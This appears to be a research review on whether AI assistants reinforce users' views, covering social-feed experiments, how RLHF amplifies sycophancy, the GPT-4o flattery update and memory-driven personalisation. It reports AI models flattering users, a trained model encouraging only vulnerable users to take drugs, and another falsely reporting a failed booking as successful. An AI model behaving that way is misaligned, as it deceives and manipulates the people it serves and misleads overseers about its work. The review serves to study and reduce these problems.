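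The extension also changed how angry and sad people said they were while scrolling, by about four to five points out of 100, but a survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the political effect lasts.

Piccardi's team designed its own ranking, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the one X was using. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. Before the study, about 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the study contains two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off.

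Switching the algorithm on moved people's political views to the right. The effect was 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect (0.02 standard deviations). The 0.12 and 0.02 figures are intention-to-treat effects, so they average over everyone in the assigned group, including people who did not stay on their assigned feed. About 85 percent of participants said they had mostly or always used the feed they were assigned.

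Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off keep following the accounts they found through it, so they still see much of the same material. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to political posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not rule out differences in personality.

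The result is not a clear case of personalised reinforcement, because the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats (from 5.4 to 9.3 percent) as well as for Republicans and independents (from 52.4 to 54.2 percent). Morosini and colleagues found a similar pattern with automated accounts. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. A move to the right reinforces a Republican's existing views, but Democrats saw more posts they would disagree with and largely kept their views.

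Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes may be too rigid to change over a short period. That can't be the whole explanation, since Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings about opponents within a week by specifically targeting hostile posts. The content of the posts probably matters too.

### Reading the null results

A study with a null result may still have missed an effect too small for it to detect. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* makes this point about the Meta experiments, which found effects on affective polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations after about six weeks. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year. The smallest effect the experiments could detect would therefore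 equal about a year of that growth. The institute concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation, but that there are other reasons to doubt that it has.

The changes to the political content people saw were also small. The average person in Nyhan's control group saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 92 in the treated group. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all content from these sources because even posts that aren't about politics can signal which side someone is on. But only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user sees is political. At that rate, the treatment removed three or four agreeable political posts a day from the feeds of people who also had television, friends and other websites.

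Participants also brought opinions formed over many years, and in the Meta studies they were in the middle of a bitter election. If a feed has already shaped someone's views, a few weeks without it may not reverse them. The users in the Meta studies had already been using the algorithmic feed, so those experiments resemble the part of Gauthier's study that switched the algorithm off, which also found no effect. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues cut agreeable content rather than adding it, and they acknowledge that adding it might have had a larger effect. If years of use had gradually hardened people's opinions, one might expect the results to depend on how long someone had been on Facebook, but they found no sign of this.

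Each of these field experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals. Their friends kept their old feeds, and friends, publishers and video makers went on posting as before. If a company changed everyone's feed at once, publishers and video makers would adapt their work to what the platform now promoted, and users would see different posts, write different posts and influence one another differently. An experiment on individuals can't measure this, so the effect of changing everyone's feed could be larger or smaller than the results suggest.

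A null result for affective polarisation doesn't show that beliefs stayed the same. X's algorithm changed views on policy without changing feelings about opponents, and the German and American news recommender had the same effect on moderates. Piccardi's experiment changed feelings, but policy views were not among its main outcomes. Certainty was not a main outcome in any of these studies, so they could have missed participants who became surer of a position they already held.

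This explains how studies could miss a real effect, but it isn't evidence that there was one. Liu, Nyhan and Yu studied different platforms with different methods, and none found that moderately changing a feed's slant had much effect on most people's attitudes. Large, rapid effects of that kind are unlikely, though small effects could still add up over years.

### What to expect of assistants

If assistants affect people as feeds do, an agreeable assistant should barely change most users' political opinions over a few weeks. Any effect should be easiest to find among people without firm views. An assistant that favours the same political side with everyone might shift opinion more than one that agrees with each user, since the clearest change in policy views on a real platform came from an algorithm that favoured one side. Any change might also persist after people stop using the assistant.

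There are good reasons to think assistants could have larger effects than this. Most of the feed experiments changed which items people could choose from or were likely to notice. An assistant writes its own answer, which is more like the opening video in Liu's experiments than the list of recommendations, and it was the opening video that moved moderates. Exposure is also more concentrated, because a person who asks an assistant about gun control gets a whole answer about it. People also ask assistants about quarrels, health worries and business plans, on which they may have no settled opinion and no party or newspaper telling them what to think.

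But assistants could also have even smaller effects than feeds. The opening videos made a case that was perhaps new to some viewers, whereas an assistant that only repeats a user's opinion adds no new argument. The effect of X's algorithm appears to have lasted because people followed new accounts, which kept supplying conservative posts. A conversation with an assistant leaves no list of followed accounts, so unless the product stores something about the user, any lasting effect depends on what the person remembers and whether they return to the subject.

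## How training on approval rewards agreement

If raters slightly favour agreement, that preference could fade or grow during RLHF. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when it grows.

### From comparisons to scores

Raters often see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model has to turn many such choices into a score for each answer. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

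P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring answer a 62 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

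Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. Some answers will agree and others will correct the mistake. If raters prefer each agreeing answer to each correcting one 62 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score agreement 0.5 higher.

However, agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still get a lower average score. Shapira and colleagues show that the average gap in scores depends on the average log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the agreeing answer wins, which gives a lot of weight to lopsided results. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60 percent of the time and the tenth wins only 1 percent of the time, agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons but gets a lower average score.

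### From scores to answers

The developer then trains the model to write answers that score well. If this went too far, the model might produce strange text that happens to please the reward model, so the standard objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base)

In this formula, π is the trained model's probability of giving each answer, and π_base is the same probability for the base model, which is the model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The number β is the optimisation strength, and the penalty matters less as β increases.

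If training achieves this objective perfectly, the result is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. So in this idealised version, training only makes some of the base model's possible answers more likely and others less likely.

Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. Shapira and colleagues prove that

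agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average exponentiated reward, e^(βr), than correcting ones, weighting each answer by its probability under the base model. Agreement with the user therefore rises exactly when this covariance is positive.

For example, suppose 40 percent of the base model's answers agree with the mistaken user, agreeing answers score 1 and correcting ones 0.5, and the optimisation strength is 2. The agreeing answers then have a weight of 0.4 × e² = 2.96 and the correcting ones 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63. Agreement rises to 2.96 / (2.96 + 1.63), or about 64 percent. The covariance formula gives the same rise of 24 percentage points. At strength 4, agreement reaches about 83 percent, even though raters chose the agreeing answer only 62 percent of the time.

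The result depends heavily on the base model. If it agreed with this mistake only 1 percent of the time, the same scores at strength 4 would raise agreement to 7 percent. When a model gives the correct answer a high probability whatever the user thinks, training has little agreement to amplify.

Stronger optimisation can also reduce agreement. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, and optimisation at strength 0.5 raises their share from 40 to 45 percent. But at strength 2 their share falls to 11 percent, because strong optimisation favours the few corrections that score 3. Shapira and colleagues use a similar example to show that the difference in average scores reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when optimisation is weak.

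### One preference, opposite answers

The derivation does not refer to any particular opinion, so a reward model that gives higher scores to answers matching the stance stated or implied in the prompt can reward opposite answers to the same question.

Suppose two users ask about rent control, one writing that it obviously works and the other that it obviously doesn't, and the numbers from the example apply to both prompts. Before training, the chance that the assistant agrees with both users is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. After training at strength 4, it is 69 percent. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with false beliefs, but their theorem covers any measurable behaviour, including agreement on contested questions.

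Raters might reward agreement for two reasons. They may favour answers that seem supportive of the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may favour answers that match their own beliefs, which rewards agreement with the user when rater and user think alike. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers.

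Whether raters reward agreement with the user or with themselves matters for echo chambers. Raters who reward agreement with any user teach the model to mirror everyone. Raters who reward only their own opinions could instead teach it a fixed political lean, if most of them share the same politics. But when users rate answers to their own questions, the rater is the user, so rewarding one's own opinion also teaches mirroring.

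### How often the scores favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using quiz questions from an existing sycophancy test. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first, and three public reward models scored them.

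Correction had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent. That share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had about 17 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest. These results fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that human comparisons show only a weak overall preference for validation. Training on such scores should therefore reduce sycophancy on many questions while increasing it on others.

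The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N has much the same effect as stronger training. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often where the earlier scores had favoured agreement, and less often where they had favoured correction. In a separate comparison, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

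The test has several limits. The same reward model sorted the prompts and then picked the answers, so the result mainly shows that its preferences carry over to answers from a different language model, and doesn't trace those preferences back to the raters. The agreeing answers may also have scored well partly because of their style. They were written under instructions never to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, and reward models may score confident answers higher. Companies often use much larger reward models than these. The prompts were mostly factual questions rather than political ones, and a few had no wrong answer, such as one that asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

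### Training on users instead of annotators

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were more likely to repeat users' views back to them, a behaviour known as sycophancy, and offered some evidence that RLHF contributed. The following year, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* documented the behaviour in five leading assistants. It also found that both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one. Neither paper established how much of the behaviour comes from RLHF and how much comes from the text that models first learn from.

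*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when approval comes from users instead of paid annotators. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. A language model played the users and rated the answers, and the researchers used the best- and worst-rated conversations to train the next version. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

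In one setting, simulated users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and gave better ratings to answers that agreed with them. The model, already fairly sycophantic, learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. The increase in agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it. It is more informative that the model's earlier safety training did not prevent the change.

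A second setting tested whether the model would treat users differently. Simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2 percent of them rewarded encouragement, and the model received background text describing these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged the 2 percent and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also targeted these users when the text identified them by a cue that didn't mention gullibility.

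A single model learned to adapt to different users from cues in the text, which is close to the behaviour that the echo-chamber claim requires. Williams and colleagues warn that the same process could create "hyper-personalized echo chambers". But the experiment had no real users, and it tested this targeting on therapy conversations, not politics.

Standard sycophancy tests often showed little or no change after this training. When only 2 percent of users rewarded bad advice, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Adding conventional safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but backfired in a ticket-booking task where the booking tool failed. The assistant trained without the filter learned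 to say falsely that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues think that annotators' ratings are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator. It can learn what pleases annotators on average, but it can't adapt to each one. Users, by contrast, have often told the model what they think just before they rate its answer.

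### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing an update to the model on April 25, 2025, and users soon complained of extravagant flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

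OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

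OpenAI's account fits Shapira and colleagues' analysis. If the primary signal scored corrections above agreement and user ratings did the opposite, giving the ratings more weight could shrink or reverse the advantage for corrections. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory, which can make agreement more personal. The episode is therefore good evidence that a change in training can make an assistant much more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about how much user ratings contributed.

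User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it after a small trial suggested that users liked it. The release process did not include a test for sycophancy at the time. Choosing between versions of a model by how much users like them resembles best-of-N selection, applied to whole models instead of answers. This kind of selection could therefore favour agreement even if nobody used the ratings in training.

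OpenAI describes an assistant that had become too agreeable in general. It does not report whether people with opposing politics got opposing answers.

### Conversations that users rated highly

The thumbs data that OpenAI used is private, but a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gives an idea of what such ratings reward. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could give the user false beliefs, or that the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In conversations that could distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, for example of a user's belief that others were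 persecuting them.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average where the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average where the user had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its moral judgement in a way that went against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. People who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it's false, so the developer can't detect the problem from their ratings.

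These results don't show that users preferred the harmful parts. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. Most people never rate anything, so those who do may differ from other users. Disempowerment is also a broader category than agreement, since it includes cases where the assistant wrote a user's messages to a romantic partner word for word.

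The study also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, had the same preference as users. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might invite disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each one 32 times, and the researchers selected the answers that the reward model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. So a preference in user ratings need not reach the model if the developer trains it on something other than those ratings, though this reward model didn't correct the problem either.

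### Complacent or sycophantic

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to the word "sycophancy". A sycophant flatters someone to gain an advantage, but a language model has no interests. They prefer "complacency", a tendency to let the user's claims go unchallenged because training rewarded agreement. They argue that calling models sycophantic blames the model, when the companies that chose the rewards are responsible. Developers can be sycophantic, for example if they deliberately make a product agreeable to keep people using it, but they can also produce a complacent model without meaning to.

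Shapira and colleagues' mathematical result supports part of this argument, because it depends only on probabilities and scores and would hold for a system with no motives. However, researchers already define sycophancy by what the model does, and Germani and Spitale's proposed measures of complacency, such as how often a model accepts a false premise, are much the same as existing measures of sycophancy.

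"Complacency" also suggests passivity, which poorly fits some of the evidence, such as a model that encourages 2 percent of users to take drugs while giving everyone else sensible advice. Neither word describes this selectivity well, which is the behaviour that matters most for personalised echo chambers.

Germani and Spitale also want people to learn to ask questions that don't already contain the answer they expect. This could help regardless of how developers train their models, since one-sided questions shifted opinions in Leung and Urminsky's experiments.

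### What developers train on now

User approval is now only part of what assistants are trained on. Sharma, McCain and colleagues write that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, though such feedback still plays a central role. Developers also train on text that language models generate from written principles, such as the constitution in which Anthropic tells Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". OpenAI's 2025 account describes a similar mixture, with reward signals for whether answers are correct, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and liked by users.

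After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. Its first statement said it would revise how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and introduce more personalisation features. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Long-term satisfaction is a better target if people come to regret being flattered, but someone whose assistant has confirmed their politics for a year may still be satisfied with that assistant.

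Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that companies offer an optional mode trained on later outcomes instead of satisfaction. These outcomes could include whether people regretted a decision, made progress towards their goals or ended up with more accurate beliefs. Users could choose an assistant that challenges them, and overrule it when they disagree. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult. Ratings arrive within seconds, but regret may take months to emerge, and by then it is hard to tell which answer was responsible. Because the mode would be optional, it might also attract mainly people who already want to be challenged.

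Other remedies keep the approval data but try to remove its bias. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced sycophancy by training models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion did not affect the right answer. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the rewards that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example, this change is a penalty of 0.5 on agreeing answers, which cancels their advantage and keeps agreement at 40 percent. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

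A penalty of this kind only prevents agreement with false beliefs from increasing, so any that was already in the base model remains. It also requires software that can recognise agreement and a way of knowing that the user is wrong. Agreement can be hard to detect when an answer expresses it through selective framing, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. On a question such as whether abortion should be legal, the developer may have no accepted fact to use in deciding when to apply the penalty.

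Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing human ratings with explicit rules or supervision by other models. This would avoid some of the raters' biases, but Williams and colleagues argue that a model can learn to exploit any imperfect source of feedback, including another language model, and their failed filter is an example.

Sycophancy seems to have fallen, according to developers' own figures. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85 percent lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, and Google DeepMind reported a reduction for Gemini 3. More recent results are mixed. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news report from April, says Opus 4.7 scored about the same on sycophancy as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. But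 Anthropic's expert testers found Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback".

These comparisons come from Anthropic's own testing tool, Petri 2.0, which scores models from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The score combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, so it can't be converted into a percentage of sycophantic answers. A good average could also hide strong agreement with a small group of users, as the standard tests did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

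## How memory and past conversations make agreement personal

A model that has learned to agree can match a particular person's views only if its input reveals them. Language models keep nothing from one request to the next, so each time a user sends a message, the product builds a new input from the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever else it has stored about the user.

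### How an assistant learns about its user

The most direct cue to a user's opinion is the wording of the question, as when someone asks why rent control works. The product also resends earlier turns with each new message, so an opinion mentioned in passing can affect a much later answer. Persistence can affect answers too. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that models became more likely to switch to the user's side of a debate over ten turns of repeated objections. Personalising the objections made no significant difference unless they used highly personal language and experiences.

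Users write custom instructions once in the product's settings, perhaps giving their job and how they like answers written, and the product inserts the same text into every conversation. Linked accounts can add information the user never told the assistant. As Jain, Park and colleagues note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Google's Gemini can use a user's web search history, and Meta's assistant draws on activity from Facebook and Instagram.

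Stored memory also works across conversations, but the product usually decides what to keep. Software picks out details from past chats, saves them as short sentences and inserts them into later ones. Some systems first search for the memories most relevant to the new question. According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, many current assistants do something simpler and include everything:

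input = [m₁, m₂, …, mₙ ‖ q]

Here each m is a saved sentence, q is the question, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. A saved note about someone's politics is therefore in the combined text even when they ask for a recipe.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories donated by people who had requested their data under European privacy law. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the memories without an explicit request. About 84 percent were grounded directly in what the user had written, and 52 percent contained psychological information, most of it about desires and goals. Beliefs, including those about oneself, appeared in only 11 percent of the psychological memories, or about 6 percent of the total. ChatGPT therefore seems to have saved far more about users' desires and goals than about their beliefs.

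### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues tested how such information changes a model's answers. They had 38 American college students with a range of political views use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday queries for two weeks. Each student sent about 90 queries on average, all in one continuous conversation. The researchers then had several models answer new questions with and without each student's context.

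Five models gave advice on ten everyday conflicts. The researchers adapted these from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases in which readers had decided that the poster was at fault. In one, a traveller goes to a free hotel during a 17-hour delay and leaves behind a friend who has no visa to exit the airport. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators in 81.5 percent of a sample.

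Each model answered without context, with the student's real conversations, and with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences that a language model wrote from those conversations. As a control, it also answered after conversations that contained nothing about the student. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers without context and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of context. Changes marked "ns" were not statistically significant.

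| Model | No context | Unrelated chats | Real conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 (ns) | +2 (ns) | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5 (ns) | +3 (ns) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6 (ns) |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

The changes that Jain and colleagues report as percentages are in percentage points. They coded each answer as 0 or 1, so their coefficient of 0.450 for Gemini means a rise of 45 points, from 30 percent to about 75 percent. A relative increase of 45 percent would have taken it only to about 44 percent. The result for GPT 5.1 is less clear than it looks in the table, because a second analysis that combined all the contexts found a significant rise of about 6 points with memory profiles.

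For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. One likely reason is that the prompt containing the profile told the model to identify the user's personality traits and use them in its answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. They could not test the memory features of commercial products, which may select and present information differently.

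The extra agreement also doesn't seem closely tailored to each user. In the two models where the researchers checked this, it did not depend on how accurately the model had inferred the student's personality. It did not vary significantly with gender or politics in any model, and three models became more agreeable even after unrelated chats. Context seems to have made these models more lenient in general. That could strengthen each user's belief that they had behaved well, but it would not by itself give a liberal and a conservative different accounts of the news.

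For politics, the researchers separately measured perspective sycophancy, which means framing information from the user's viewpoint without openly endorsing that viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each proposed government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students did not know which answer was which, and rated how closely each reflected their own politics on a scale from 1 to 4.

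Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average, but answers were closer to the student's views when the model could work out the student's politics from the conversations. Each student rated the model's guess about their views from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. For each one-point increase in this rating, Claude's answers were 0.20 points closer to the student's views and GPT 4.1 Mini's were 0.12 points closer.

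This finding comes closer to supporting the echo-chamber claim. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much each student revealed, and students who discuss politics with a chatbot may differ in other ways. The political test also used only raw conversations, so it can't show whether memory profiles would have increased the mirroring the way they increased leniency.

### Whether the details matter

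Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when a model receives somebody else's profile, which Jain's study did not. They gave 14 models messages from invented users, each written to draw unwarranted agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A different user's profile changed it little, so the models were responding to what the profile contained. The increase from the correct profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

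Past conversations with a personal element had a weaker effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 2 points even when they belonged to a different user. A long exchange about maths, science and coding slightly lowered inappropriate agreement. These results support the view that some of the extra agreement is specific to the user and some comes from personal conversation in general.

A single remembered sentence about a user can change which sources an assistant cites. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, six GPT-6 and Claude models answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, using the same ten search results for every user. A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A memory that the user was a Republican moved citations to the right, equivalent to swapping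 one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. The shift for Democrats was smaller and not significant, perhaps because the models' citations already leaned left.

Indirect clues had much less effect. The memory that a user was a college professor or an estate agent, occupations that lean strongly towards one party in the United States, made no significant difference, and neither did a control memory about a houseplant. But when the memory described someone who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54 percent of answers, up from 24 percent. The three OpenAI models never cited one. This memory made some users more likely to come across material that fitted their suspicions, although citing an article is not the same as endorsing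 it.

### What the memory benchmarks found

Benchmarks published in 2026 give very different impressions of how often stored memories cause sycophancy. PersistBench has the most alarming figures. Each of its 200 sycophancy tests pairs invented memories with a question that the model should answer without regard to the user's beliefs. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8 percent, and the lowest was GPT-5.2's, at 59 percent.

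Pulipaka and colleagues used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the most effective ones. They also had each model answer three times and counted the test as failed if any answer was bad. The high failure rates therefore don't measure how often assistants with memory are sycophantic in ordinary use. Turning memory off reduced failures substantially, which shows that memories can cause the problem.

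In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured a wider problem that they call over-personalisation. Their 1,700 test items cover irrelevant references to the user, repetitive answers and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. Sycophancy accounts for less than a quarter of the items, so its separate scores are more informative here. For example, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting users' factual mistakes fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, depending on the memory system. The memory systems often retrieved notes unrelated to the question, and the models gave those notes more weight than the question.

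The benchmark MIST isolates the effect of memory better, because it compares stored memories with the full conversation they came from. For *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They later asked the model a related question and counted how often it switched from the correct answer it had given without any context to the one that fitted the user's mistake.

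With the full conversation in its input, GPT-5.2 did this on 5.7 percent of the moral questions. With memories from commercial systems, the rate was 41.2 percent for Mem0, 34.3 percent for MemOS and 18.1 percent for Zep. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose only from 1.1 percent to between 2.6 and 3.7 percent. The moral questions came from a collection that excluded controversial norms, so the models were not just deferring to users on matters of reasonable disagreement.

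Bensal and colleagues trace much of the increase to the step that turns conversations into memories. This step tends to save the user's claim and discard the assistant's correction. With Mem0, later sycophancy on moral questions was almost as high when the assistant had challenged the user's mistake (42.1 percent) as when it had supported it (43.7 percent).

The effect was much larger when the user accepted the assistant's correction. Later sycophancy on the moral questions then fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent with Mem0 and from 31.0 to 5.8 percent with MemOS. Memory can therefore preserve a change of mind as well as a mistake. But users who never concede the point don't get this benefit. Memory may store their beliefs without the assistant's objections, and reinforcement is the greatest concern for these users.

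### Why tests without a user can mislead

Most tests of language models ask one question at a time and tell the model nothing about the user. Jain's results show that this can produce the wrong ranking. Without context, GPT 5.1 was more sycophantic than Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 41 percent compared with 30 percent. With memory profiles, Gemini rose to about 75 percent and GPT 5.1 to only about 44 percent.

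Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared this kind of offline test with the answers people get in their own accounts. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste prompts into their own chatbot accounts and copy back the answers. They also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user history. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93 percent of the offline answers but only 35 percent of those from users' accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, the answers from users' accounts included all four options.

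The comparison measured how much the answers varied, not whether they agreed with the user, and it did not cover politics. Some of the variation may also have come from other differences between a consumer app and direct model access, such as the app's own instructions. The study is therefore good evidence that offline tests miss variation between users, but not that this variation is sycophancy.

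Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate real accounts by giving the models information about simulated users. Adding past conversations, whether chosen at random or for their relevance to the question, produced less varied answers than real accounts did. Adding a written profile tended to produce more varied answers than real accounts did. An audit could therefore overstate how differently a product treats its users if it relies on profiles, and understate it if it relies on past conversations.

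### Useful personalisation and reinforcement

An assistant can tailor an answer to a user without reinforcing their beliefs. Suppose it has stored that a user rents a flat, has never studied economics and believes that rent control works. She asks about the research on rent control. A useful answer might avoid jargon and begin with what the policy means for tenants. It would explain that rent control can help existing tenants stay in their homes but can also lead landlords to sell or convert flats, leaving fewer to rent. A reinforcing answer might tell her that she is right and describe the benefits for tenants like her, without mentioning the effect on supply.

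Both answers are personalised, and every factual statement in both could be true. The useful answer fits its explanation of the research to her circumstances, while the reinforcing one selects findings that fit her opinion. Reversing the stored belief would reveal the difference, because the useful answer should still report the same findings with the same confidence, whereas the reinforcing one would now dwell on the shortage of flats.

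This test doesn't suit every request. If she wanted help writing a speech in favour of rent control, the answer should follow her view. Preferences can also be hard to separate from beliefs. Someone who likes a newspaper may be glad to see it cited first, but if she likes it because it shares her politics, citing it first also narrows what she reads.

She would probably find it hard to tell which kind of answer she had received, since she sees only one. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over several sessions, people gave chatbots with and without memory similar ratings for competence and for the appropriateness of their responses. These ratings don't measure whether the answers were equally balanced.

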